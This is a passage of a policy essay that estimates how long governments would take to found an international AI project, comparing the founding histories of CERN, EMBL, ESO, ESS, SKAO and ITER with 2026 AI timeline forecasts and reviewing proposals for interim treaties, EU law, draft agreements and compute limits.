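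The median time from first proposal to legal entity for the six organizations is about 17 years, halfway between EMBL and ITER. Adding the collider as a seventh case that has not yet succeeded raises the median to about 22 years, the time taken by ITER, the fourth-fastest. If there were as many failures as successes, fewer than half of the proposals would have produced an organization within 30 years.

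Some projects missing from the record may still be founded. Someone surveying laboratories in 2005 would have left out the European Spallation Source, which had a finished design but no host, and might have concluded that laboratories are either founded within 12 years or abandoned. The linear collider is left out today, but if governments founded it in 2035, it would be one of the slowest successes in the record.

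Choosing famous, expensive facilities has the opposite effect, because governments may found smaller laboratories more quickly. Working out how far the two biases cancel would require a list of every proposal, including the forgotten ones.

Guest's averages have the same problem. He looked for data on what share of proposed agreements governments conclude and found none he considered good, so he estimated the 40% separately, largely by judgement. Four of his five sets also measure only the time to signature, and by that measure the Council of Europe's AI convention is already a success.

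## Could an AI project founded at these speeds exist before transformative AI?

If someone formally proposed a joint AI project on 1 January 2027 and governments founded it at CERN's pace, it would become a legal entity in October 2031. Several forecasters who updated their estimates in autumn 2026 expect AI to match or surpass human researchers before then. On slower forecasts, the project would exist before AI reaches that level.

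The table applies the other lead times to the same starting date. The second column counts from the first proposal. In the third, government talks begin on 1 January 2027, so it leaves out the years that scientists spent persuading ministries to negotiate.

| Pace | Legal entity, counting from first proposal | Legal entity, counting from start of talks |
|---|---|---|
| CERN | October 2031 | October 2029 |
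| EMBL | mid-2038 | about 2030 |
| ESO | July 2037 | mid-2030 |
| ESS | about 2049 | mid-2031 |
| SKAO | 2056 | spring 2032 |
| ITER | December 2048 | late 2032 |

CERN was the fastest to reach a signed agreement, and ITER was the fastest to ratify one. A project that matched both would have a signed agreement in July 2030 and become a legal entity in June 2031, only four months earlier than if it matched CERN at both stages.

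Researchers have been calling for a "CERN for AI" since at least 2017, so by a strict count the project is already about nine years old. But its supporters still disagree about what it would do, a question that EMBL's founders settled before their treaty talks. The realistic date at CERN's pace is therefore between the dates in the two columns, in 2030 or 2031.

### What are the forecasters predicting?

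Forecasts of AI progress often give dates for different events. One such event is the *automated coder*, which AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, gave a median date of mid-2028, meaning he thought the event equally likely to come before or after then. His colleague Eli Lifland's median was mid-2030.

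OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an *automated AI researcher* that works under human supervision. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions. This is a company's goal for its own product, so it deserves less trust than an independent forecast. OpenAI claims it met its previous goal on time, which was to build an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under direction. But it based that claim on its own measurements, and people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

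*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. In June, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts gave a median of 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the panel used a demanding definition, which required the AI to outperform an expert in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

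Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also uses a demanding definition of AGI, the full range of human cognitive abilities, but he expects it in 2028 or 2029, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). The annual *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027", but Lee points out that it doesn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to say for certain whether the prediction was right.

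None of these events is the same as transformative AI. Businesses and governments could take years to reorganize around a system that outperforms experts, which would give a project more time. But a project meant to influence how companies develop AI would need to exist earlier, probably before AI systems do most of the research on their successors.

### Why did some forecasts shorten in November?

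On 5 November 2026 the research group METR published a report on AI development at Anthropic, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks there. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the researchers concluded that progress was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, gives METR's uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

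Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a *superhuman AI researcher* would likely arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

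These forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose. AI Futures Project clarified in August that its dates describe progress at the fastest technically feasible pace. If governments or companies did slow it, the founders of a joint project would have more time.

The November update warrants caution. Its largest single source was METR's report, but Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

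Naam makes a broader objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than influential forecasts assume, and that the gap is growing. This is a strong argument against extrapolating from benchmarks. It is weaker against the November forecast because that forecast relied mainly on progress inside Anthropic, and Naam had little data from there.

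The next table shows which founding paces would produce a legal entity before each forecast date.

| Forecast or target | Event | Date | In time from first proposal | In time from start of talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 | none | none |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | none | none |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | none | none |
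| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 | none | CERN, if AGI comes late in 2029 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2030 | none | CERN and EMBL |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | CERN | all except ITER |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AGI | 2050 | all except SKAO | all |

Combining CERN's time to signature with ITER's ratification time gives June 2031, which falls between the same two forecasts as October 2031, so the fourth column would not change.

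At CERN's pace, the project would exist in October 2031, a year before Metaculus' median date for general AI, but that median leaves a 50% chance that general AI comes earlier than the median date. In October 2031 the project would also only just be able to sign contracts in its own name, and training a leading AI system takes months even for an established company (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*).

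### How much should we trust these dates?

Forecasters have moved their AGI estimates earlier, in one case by decades. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018 and had moved to 2027 by December 2022. Hassabis told Axios in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, then shortened this to two to three years by October 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). His DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg recently raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, Inc. Russia reports.

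Over the past 18 months, forecasters more often expected too little AI progress than too much. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

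OpenAI's target for an automated researcher was 18 months away when the company repeated it in September 2026. If it takes three times as long, the slow end of Todd's range, the researcher will arrive in March 2031, still seven months before a project founded at CERN's pace would exist. The calculation is rough because Todd derived his rule from predictions over shorter periods.

Researchers disagree about how close AGI is. The technology site Cybernews surveyed 103 of them in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought AGI already existed, while 52% thought it still needed a fundamental breakthrough. The survey was too small to settle much, but a founding plan that only works on one timeline would be risky.

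### Would an AI project be faster to found than a laboratory?

An AI project could start with computers that already exist, in buildings that already have power. It could buy them or rent time on them, and if plans changed, it could redirect them more quickly than engineers could repurpose ITER's vacuum vessel. For example, in August 2026 OpenAI restricted where staff could run its Astra model. Over the next week, the computing capacity used in research on models of that class fell by 59%, and about 85% of the freed capacity went to work on other models.

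The six cases partly support the idea that ready equipment saves time. EMBL's scientists began work in the year it became a legal entity, using borrowed rooms and another laboratory's accelerator, whereas ITER will start research more than 26 years after its founding. But both examples concern the time after founding, so they don't show whether ready equipment makes founding itself faster.

Existing technology helped much less with the founding itself. Baade proposed ESO's telescopes because he could copy designs from California, but governments still took 10.6 years to create the organization. ESS had a finished design six years before it had a site. ITER is the best evidence that existing technology could save time, because its engineers spent 8.6 years on planned design work before the treaty talks, and an AI project could probably skip most of that work.

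Renting would also become harder at the scale needed to compete with the leading companies. In 2024 Belfield estimated that the largest training run feasible by 2030 would need a data centre with tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, at a cumulative cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) forecasts that the largest run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Sastry and colleagues describe the chip supply chain as highly inelastic, meaning manufacturers cannot quickly increase output when demand rises. Governments might therefore have to outbid companies for chips or take over capacity those companies already use.

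The price of an AI project could rise sharply while governments negotiated, so a contribution that seemed generous in 2027 might not buy a competitive system in 2031. The six cases suggest that rising costs would cause delay. ITER's partners spent three years on a cheaper design, and when ESS's costs increased, its members had to argue again about who would pay. Neither project was trying to keep up with private competitors whose spending was growing.

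Fear might make governments act faster. Forethought argues that leaders who believed AGI was close would see a risk of losing all power to whichever country built it first, and would no longer behave as they do today. None of the six organizations was founded in response to a disaster or an immediate threat, so they are not evidence either way. The Chernobyl conventions took five months, and Guest forecast four years for a US–China agreement, but neither involved building a laboratory.

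Fear could also have the opposite effect. A government that thinks it is about to win a race may prefer a national project to one that requires other countries' consent. Forethought thinks American leaders are more likely to compare AI to electricity or the internet than to expect a sudden explosion in its abilities. If so, they would have less reason to hurry.

### What could make it slower?

The main arguments for a longer lead time are about what governments would have to agree on before signing, which directly affects the founding date.

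CERN's founders kept their research separate from weapons, which helped governments agree, but the founders of an AI project probably could not do the same. None of the six cases shows how long governments would need without that separation. Talks would probably take longer, but this is conjecture.

Negotiators would also have to agree on secrecy rules that CERN did not need, so they could not copy those articles from CERN's convention. A *model's weights* are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the weights too. Forethought warns that involving more countries could make such theft harder to prevent. It proposes encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founding members, so that no one could use the model unless two thirds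 of the members agreed.

Governments would also struggle to learn what they were negotiating about. ITER's partners had a cost estimate from their own engineers, but Mother Jones notes that AI companies decide how much access outside evaluators such as METR get. Anthropic withheld parts of METR's report because it considered them commercially sensitive. Officials might need new disclosure laws before they could judge how far ahead the companies were.

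Rivalry between powerful states does not always prevent a shared laboratory. The United States and the Soviet Union launched ITER during the Cold War, and China helped found SKAO alongside Britain and Australia. Cost and the choice of site delayed ITER more than hostility between its members did. But neither a fusion experiment nor a radio telescope was likely to give one country a decisive advantage over the others. Belfield, who favours an AI project led by the United States and its allies, warns that institutions of this kind may take years or decades to build.

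Forethought's plan gives the United States 52% of the votes and leaves China out of the founding group, on the assumption that the United States would not accept China's membership. These terms could make American participation easier to secure, but they could also prolong talks with the other countries, since no single member of the six organizations had a majority of the votes. Britain's objections to ESO's voting rules suggest that how votes are divided can matter to countries even when they are only building a telescope.

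The least tested difficulty is that companies already own the technology. ITER's history suggests this could cause some delay. Its partners took 19 months to arrange their engineering design stage, partly because they had to agree on intellectual property, even though they were governments that already worked together. An AI project would need models, staff and trade secrets from firms that compete with one another.

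Forethought proposes that the project hire one or more of these companies to develop the AI, so it might not have to build a research team from scratch. But members would also agree to stop frontier training for AI research outside the project. CERN's members did not have to close their national accelerators, and ESS met resistance from researchers who only feared losing some funding. Companies would have far more to lose under this ban, and could lobby against it in every parliament that had to ratify the agreement.

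## How could an international AI project be founded sooner?

Founders who want to save more than a year or two have to shorten the years before signature. Ratification took 11 to 22 months for the five organizations founded by treaty, so removing it could save no more than that.

### Fewer founders and a temporary treaty

Countries could sign a treaty sooner if fewer of them were invited and they had less to agree on. Forethought proposes nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share secret intelligence, and chip production depends on companies in the other four. They would sign an interim treaty, then settle the permanent terms within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. Other countries and large companies could join later.

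The model for founding an international AI project sooner is Intelsat, the organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), American officials chose to negotiate with a small group because they wanted a quick result. Talks began after the United States passed a satellite law in August 1962. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements in 1964, and Intelsat launched its first satellite the next year.

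The permanent agreements took about twice as long as the interim ones, from the opening of talks in February 1969 until they took effect in February 1973. Intelsat had more members by then, so the two negotiations are not strictly comparable, but the interim terms probably saved its founders a year or two. The interim terms also let Intelsat cover every inhabited continent before the permanent talks had made much progress.

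CERN's record supports an interim treaty, since its interim agreement took effect in eleven weeks, while its convention took fifteen months. The case for a small group is weaker. ESO had only five founders and still took 10.6 years, because France, one of the five, was not ready to pay.

Another reason CERN's interim agreement was quick is that it was cheap. Forethought wants its project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so the nine governments would have to argue about very large contributions before signing even the temporary treaty.

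A harder problem is whether the United States would accept less power when the permanent terms were settled. Under Intelsat's interim terms, the United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. In return it promised to renegotiate, and the permanent agreements capped its share at 40%. Forethought's plan would give the United States 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and at least six of the nine founders, so the United States could block such a decision but not pass one alone.

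The United States gave up its majority in a satellite network, but I doubt that it would give up a majority in the organization that controlled AGI, especially up to five years after AGI arrived, when its partners might have little left to bargain with. The partners can see this too, so they would probably demand strong guarantees in the interim treaty, which would slow the talks somewhat. Forethought does propose guarantees, such as allowing each founder's leaders to shut down the project's data centres, but governments would have to negotiate those as well.

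The other founders would also have more bargaining power than Intelsat's did. European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system but realized they lacked the technology. Several of Forethought's proposed founders could threaten to withhold equipment that American chip companies need. This might get them better terms, but probably not a faster agreement. Forethought presents the plan as unfinished and expects many of its details to be wrong.

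In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, also wants a small coalition that grows, but he would start with different work. Countries and companies would first design secure chips and data centres together, then work on safety research, and only later combine their efforts to build the most capable AI. He chose this order because thieves would probably steal any advances that the partners pooled before they had good security.

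This order also fits how governments founded CERN, because joint research on chip security costs far less than a leading AI system. However, the secure data centres would be expensive, and on short timelines companies might build very advanced AI before the coalition reached its later steps.

### Using EU law

European governments could avoid a new treaty. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a *Joint Undertaking*, a body that the EU can create under Article 187 of one of its existing treaties to run a research programme. National parliaments would not have to ratify anything. The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank behind the proposal, commissioned a comparison of six legal models and rejected CERN's as too slow.

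The think tank's main evidence is EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking for Europe's shared supercomputers, which began operating ten months after it was proposed. At that pace, an AI project proposed on 1 January 2027 would be operating by November.

The ten months are not comparable with CERN's 4.8 years, though, because the count starts at a formal proposal for a particular legal body, and officials have usually done much of the preparation by then. ESS also looks fast if we start counting late enough, since it became a legal entity two months after its council's first meeting.

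EuroHPC also had trouble hiring. It recruited only 21 staff in 2023, which brought its total to 36, and it blamed a shortage of specialists and its small administrative team. Petropoulos and colleagues add that it had accepted avoidable restrictions on hiring and that its governance rules were ambiguous. They want an AI project to have more freedom over salaries and the nationality of its staff. It would need this freedom because it would be competing with AI companies for the same researchers.

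Money is the larger obstacle. The proposed laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The total is at least 16 times the original limit on ESS's construction cost. The EU, national governments and companies would share the cost, but Article 187 does not specify how they would divide it. At ESS, a ready legal form saved perhaps one or two years, but the founders had already spent more than 15 years looking for a host that would pay. A Joint Undertaking would probably save a similar amount of time.

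Some European researchers would prefer a treaty. Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, argue that CERN's convention gives it legitimacy and stable, long-term funding. They also value CERN's independence from industry, from any single country and from bodies such as the European Commission. They were criticizing the Commission's current AI programmes, but a Joint Undertaking would not meet their standard either, because it would depend on EU institutions and take money from companies.

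Researchers need stable funding, but governments can promise it without a treaty. CERN's convention, which is a treaty, barred members from withdrawing for seven years, while ESS's statutes, which rest on an EU regulation, barred them for more than eleven. Independence is harder to secure without a treaty, since the EU institutions that create a Joint Undertaking can later change its rules.

European governments could get some of both by starting with a Joint Undertaking and replacing it with a treaty organization later. SKAO's partners did something similar. They started with a British company, and once the treaty was in force, moving the company's staff and assets to the new organization took three and a half months.

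None of this would bring in the countries that lead in AI. Petropoulos and colleagues expect the first members to be European states and trusted partners such as Canada. These countries could found a laboratory quickly and still have no say over what American and Chinese companies build.

### How much would a ready text help?

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have already drafted a full agreement for governments to use, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and think that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. They argue that world leaders may one day suddenly decide to act, and should then have measures ready to adopt.

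Under the proposed agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, monitored those above 10²², and restricted research on better training methods. The agreement would not found a laboratory, and a jointly monitored AI project appears only as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions later.

Having a draft treaty ready would shorten only the drafting stage, which took CERN's provisional Council fourteen months. The founders of ESO and SKAO had CERN's convention to copy and still spent more than a year drafting their own conventions, so a ready draft for an AI project would be unlikely to save more than about a year.

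Negotiators would still have to settle the numbers, and existing proposals are far apart. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed earlier proposals and found that the size of training run at which regulation would begin ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Forethought's project would let its members train models without approval up to 10²⁷ calculations, a thousand times the threshold for MIRI's proposed ban.

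Any limit on computing would also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued through four years of talks, a model trained at the limit would be as capable as one that needed 81 times as much computing when the drafters chose the limit. Scher and colleagues would therefore let governments change the limits during the talks and afterwards. CERN's drafters avoided a similar problem by setting a minimum energy for the accelerator and leaving its design open.

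Preparing the inspections early would probably save more time than preparing the text. Inspectors would have to find the world's AI chips and check how their owners use them. They would currently need physical access, because remote methods are at an early stage. Scher and colleagues propose allowing no more than 16 leading chips, worth about $500,000 in total in 2025, to operate together outside a monitored site. Engineers could develop and test inspection tools now, without waiting for diplomats.

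The best evidence that early technical work saves time is the speed of the Chernobyl conventions, which governments based on existing IAEA guidelines. But ESS had a finished design for six years before it had a host, so such work saves time only once governments want the result.

Brundage thinks the main obstacle to a CERN for AI is that nobody has a detailed plan that deals with the interests of companies and governments. Scher and colleagues have written a detailed plan for the agreement they propose, but say the political will for it does not yet exist. ESO's history supports their view, because its founders had a draft convention almost eight years before they signed one. EMBL's history partly supports Brundage. Britain changed its mind after the biologists offered a smaller plan that was easier to justify, although more detail alone would not have persuaded it.

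### Should governments start with something else?

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI consider a CERN for AI a distraction. They think governments might agree to build a new laboratory, but that it would lag behind the leading companies and so do little for safety. They think merging those companies into one project and pausing everyone else might do more, but they do not expect companies or governments to accept it. They would rather have governments first agree on *red lines*, limits that no developer may cross, and then create an agency like the IAEA to check compliance.

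This would spare governments the arguments over sites, designs and construction costs that delayed ITER and ESS. The IAEA, which needed only offices to start work, became a legal entity faster than any of the six organizations.

But red lines are hard to trust without inspections, and inspections can take a long time to negotiate, as the 9.4-year average for nuclear safeguards agreements suggests.

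When governments agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, they already had an agency that could inspect. They approved the IAEA's statute in 1956 and gave it a larger role under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, as Scholefield and colleagues note. Supporters of this plan are therefore mistaken to use nuclear weapons as an example of governments agreeing on rules first and building the institution afterwards, which they say is the usual order. Governments could also start with the institution for AI, by founding a small agency for testing and information now and giving it powers of inspection once they agree on the limits.

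Other researchers think even this is too ambitious. According to Scholefield and colleagues, they consider new treaties impractical in the short to medium term because of rivalry between states, different approaches to regulation, and slow negotiation and ratification. They would rely on voluntary standards and existing bodies, such as the United Nations, the G7 and national AI safety institutes, which can act without waiting for a treaty. The British and American institutes, for example, have worked together to evaluate models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

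Existing organizations helped to found some of the six. UNESCO, for example, brought governments together to discuss CERN, but it could not pay for a laboratory. Voluntary cooperation is well suited to testing models and setting standards, but it is a poor way to get governments to commit tens of billions of euros or companies to stop training their own models.

A *framework convention* is a compromise between these approaches. Governments first sign a treaty with general obligations, then add the details in later agreements called protocols, as they did with the United Nations climate convention. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, two legal scholars whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, recommend naming the likely protocols at the start and setting a timetable for each, so that the first treaty does not remain too vague to be useful.

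EMBL was founded similarly, as a special project under the EMBC treaty. That treaty gave the biologists a forum, but governments needed another two years to sign and ratify a separate agreement for the laboratory. A framework convention on AI could help governments start discussing a shared laboratory, but they would face the hard negotiation over money later.

### Slowing AI down while governments negotiate

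Governments and companies could also slow AI development instead of speeding up the founding process. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that at the 2026 World Economic Forum the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

The time available depends on who pauses. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even the fastest of the five treaty ratifications, ITER's, took eleven months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. That is still less than the 2.8 years CERN's founders needed to get from their first conference of government delegates to a legal entity.

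A short slowdown in AI development could still give governments time to found a project they were already negotiating. If talks began in January 2027 and went at CERN's pace, the project would be founded in October 2029. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. A one-year delay to that target wouldn't be enough, but a two-year delay would move it to March 2030, five months after the project's founding.

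Finke proposes a longer period. Governments would limit the size of training runs for five years while a new organization worked out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it.

Five years would have been just long enough to found CERN, counting from its first proposal. Counting from the start of government talks, five years would also have been enough for ESO, EMBL and ESS, and the two-year extension would have allowed enough time for SKAO and ITER. This proposal would give a joint project the most time of any discussed here.

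But governments would have to negotiate the limit first, and the one detailed forecast of a comparable agreement between the United States and China estimated that negotiations would take about four years. Governments would gain time only if they could agree on a limit much faster than on a laboratory. That is possible, because they would not have to choose a site or share construction costs.

The five years would also be less secure than they sound. A limit on computing would not stop progress, because developers could still improve their data and algorithms. If companies expected the limit to expire, they could spend the period preparing to expand as soon as it ended. Finke would also let a country withdraw in exceptional circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time any company has taken to build a leading AI data centre.

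One option is to relax the limit only once governments have created a global AI project. Finke doubts this would work, because such a project might need more cooperation than governments have ever managed. If the agreement required a particular country to take part, that country could also keep the limit in place by refusing to join. SKAO's founders gave Australia, South Africa and Britain similar power over their convention, although a refusal in that case would only have delayed a telescope.

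### What have governments agreed to?

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI. In September 2026 they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two countries had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The plans he described did not include a shared laboratory or limits on training. Bessent expected the two countries to keep competing, and in September President Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

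The dialogue resembles the first step in MIRI's staged plan, which begins with transparency and trust-building measures. Under the counting rule, it does not mark the start of a joint project's founding period, because neither government has proposed a shared facility. The 1985 Geneva summit went slightly further, because Reagan and Gorbachev named fusion as a field for joint work. ITER became a legal entity almost 22 years later.

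European leaders have come closer to proposing a laboratory. In February 2025 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, said she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI. Hoos and Irgens report that the Commission has since compared two programmes to CERN: AI Gigafactories, a series of supercomputers across Europe, and AI for Science, which consists largely of research grants. They reject the comparison because neither programme creates an independent research centre that its member states govern together. They want a coalition of EU states and like-minded countries to found such a centre themselves.
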